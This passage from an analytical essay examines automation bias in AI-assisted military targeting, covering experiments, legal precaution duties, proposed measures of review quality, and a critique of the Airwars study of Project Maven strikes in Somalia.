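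Kahn and colleagues studied errors more directly. Each of 236 cadets classified ten aircraft, then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the rate was an estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, based on the paper's statistical model.

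Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the much bigger problem, but that figure is doubtful. They say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about what they would get by counting every easier trial with AI advice. If they did count every such trial, a cadet who was right from the start and had the AI's agreement may have been counted as rejecting good advice.

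Cadets resemble targeting staff in their training and future careers, but they had no targeting experience, and matching three shapes is much simpler than judging who lives in a building. Everyone also worked under a short time limit, so the results can't show whether more time would have helped.

The order of the task probably made their results look better too. They had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst who works from a software-generated list sees the suggestion first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of software for medical emergencies, describes earlier experiments in which people short of time seemed more likely to stick with whichever judgement came first, the AI's or their own. Another experiment found that advice given at the start made people faster under time pressure at similar accuracy, so an army has good reason to present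 it that way.

The best direct evidence on time pressure comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathologists made assessments with and without AI advice, and with and without a time limit. The study measured how far they moved towards the AI's answer, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). Clear cases of automation bias occurred about 7 per cent of the time, and time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Pathologists are probably a better stand-in for imagery analysts than students are, because they judge images professionally and their mistakes can be fatal.

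More time per target does not reliably improve review. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more to lose took longer over their decisions but tended to rely more on the AI when it was wrong. This was a trend and not a firm result, but one would expect the opposite if deliberation time measured care.

Reviewers also need to be able to say when there isn't enough evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less likely to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, 853 people could not choose whether to receive advice. Money for correct answers made them somewhat more willing to admit ignorance, but most of the AI's effect remained. For a targeting officer, "I don't know" means sending the file back to the analysts, so saying it less often could matter more than a few wrong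 identifications.

Studies of automation bias disagree partly because they use different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI inputs made no detectable difference to their participants' battlefield decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could see for themselves. Staff in a targeting office can usually see the target only through the same sensors that feed the software.

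The experiments support a weaker claim than the critics make. Time pressure probably makes trained people rely somewhat more on the software, but the experiments don't suggest that it makes most of them approve whatever the software recommends. None of the experiments gave people hundreds of targets a day, or a commander who judged them by how many they produced. If Israeli officers did approve people as targets in 20 seconds, orders and quotas seem a likelier explanation than trust in the software. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the real problem was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, a reviewer with plenty of time would still have approved targets backed by weak evidence, because the rules allowed it.

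### Reviews that take the same time

Two staffs can average the same number of minutes per target but do very different work. The average doesn't show the split between easy and hard cases, or whether the reviewers check different things.

Suppose three reviewers each take ten minutes on a target, and each would miss 20 per cent of the bad targets on their own. If they work independently, all three miss a bad target 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second and third reviewers just reread the first one's summary and agree with it, the team misses 20 per cent. Both methods take 30 person-minutes per target, but the second method lets through 25 times as many bad targets.

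Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, because they share sources. A lawyer and a commander looking at the same Maven screen will both miss whatever isn't on it. This is one reason the repeated reviews of the school in Minab did so little good.

Woodcock and Dorsey also relay what a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said about that database. Internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that records had gone years without review, and that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. If he is right, the shortage of review time was worst in peacetime, and calculations from wartime strike totals would not show it.

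Review time can also be wasted when the reviewer has no power to refuse a strike. An American lawyer can only advise the commander, while an Israeli lawyer can block the attack, so 20 minutes of the American lawyer's time protects civilians less unless the commander listens. Somebody evidently spent enough time on the Iran target list to notice that it was old, but commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings.

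### Why the law sets no minimum

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

"Feasible" depends on the circumstances, including how urgent the threat is and what information the force can get. A squad about to fire at soldiers may justify a check of only a few minutes, but an apartment block that has been on a target list for three years does not, because the force had time to send a drone to observe it. No fixed number of minutes would suit both cases.

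Proportionality has no formula either. Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have reached the same decision. The final decision might take a minute if the preparation was good, and a slow decision could still be unreasonable if it relied on a false estimate of who was in the building. If the law set a minimum review time, reviewers could easily meet it by leaving the file open without reading it.

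Short review times can still be evidence of a legal violation, even though they are not violations in themselves. If logs showed that nobody had opened a target's file, the force would struggle to argue that it had done everything feasible to verify the target.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast targeting will change what counts as reasonable. If every force approves targets in seconds, a commander who takes seconds will look normal, and lawyers may start to accept more civilian deaths as unavoidable mistakes. The word "feasible" offers a fairly good answer. A force that chooses its own pace can usually choose a slower one, so it should not be able to blame the pace for a lack of time to check. That answer works less well against an enemy attacking at the same speed.

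Proposals to tighten the rules generally don't rely on review time per target. Shereshevsky and Shany discuss two limits based on what a strike would do. One would presume that a strike proposed with AI is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. The other would allow such strikes to harm civilians only when the target is of high value. They admit that "high value" would be hard to define and that the enemy might respond by hiding among more civilians.

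### Better evidence than minutes

Rejection rates are the easiest improvement, since a force need only count its refusals. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 candidates are wrong. If reviewers reject 20, they have approved at least 80 wrong targets, even if every rejection was correct. If they reject 100, they may have caught every mistake, but rejecting 100 at random would have caught only about ten. This is another one-sided test, which can show that reviewers missed errors but not that they caught them. The rate is also hard to interpret without some idea of how often the software is wrong.

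Time logs would show how long reviewers spent on each target, whereas outsiders can estimate only an average. An investigator could see how many targets got less than two minutes and whether reviewers spent longer on inhabited buildings. Logs would be more useful if they also recorded what reviewers opened, because reading the original imagery is a different kind of check from reading the software's summary of it.

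A force could measure review quality most directly by seeding the queue with targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does the same kind of test by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between 83 and 94 per cent. Running the test on both busy and quiet days would show whether less time per target leads to more mistakes.

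Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the people who design them don't know how the software usually fails. The force would also need a completely reliable way to remove any false target that reviewers approved, because a failure could lead to a strike on a family's home. Using recorded cases in an exercise would avoid that danger, but reviewers might be more careful if they knew it was an exercise. No army appears to have published results from such a test on its targeting staff.

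Outcomes matter most to the people being bombed, but they are a slow and ambiguous measure of review quality. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Defense Department report on the 2025 campaign in Yemen. The report came out more than a year after the campaign. American forces were hitting fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen, so they were under much less pressure than in Iran. The death toll alone can't show whether reviewers missed the civilians or a commander expected deaths and judged them proportionate. To tell which happened, investigators would need the estimate of civilian harm that staff made before each strike.

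### The Somalia study

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which tries to judge AI targeting by its outcomes. It compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017 (the date is from Manson's book), when Maven's image-recognition software reached an airbase there. The software was an early version that found objects in drone video, not the later Maven Smart System.

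The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike and days per strike, which are new calculations.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
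| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Average days per strike | 11 | 4.8 |

Deaths more than tripled, and much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and 19 came from more deaths per strike.

The rise in the share of harmful strikes could also be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is between 31 and 35. If the true rate had not changed, a gap that large would still appear roughly 15 to 30 per cent of the time. This calculation treats strikes as independent, which they aren't quite, but it is a good reason not to rely heavily on the change from one in seven to one in five.

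Other things also changed, any of which could have raised the number of deaths even if software had no effect. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The new policy covered the last nine months of Shabibi's "before" period, so that period mixes strict and loose rules. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

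No one outside the Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven. A stronger study would compare those strikes with others from the same months, or compare Somalia with a place where the rules loosened but the software was not introduced. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) makes the fairly cautious claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim, but they don't show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths, and they can't rule out that it prevented some. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the summary of its reply contains no figures.

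A general shortage of reviewers is very unlikely to explain the deaths, though the study does not make this point. Even after the increase, American forces in Somalia carried out one strike every 4.8 days. A single review position staffed around the clock could have provided 115 hours of staff time per strike, far more than any staff in Gaza or Iran could have. Finding and watching targets would have used much of that time, and reviewers may still have had only minutes to decide on a strike against a vehicle on a road.

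Outsiders now have less official information for repeating the comparison. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still publishes its count of strikes, which had reached 104 for the year by the end of November, or about one every three days.
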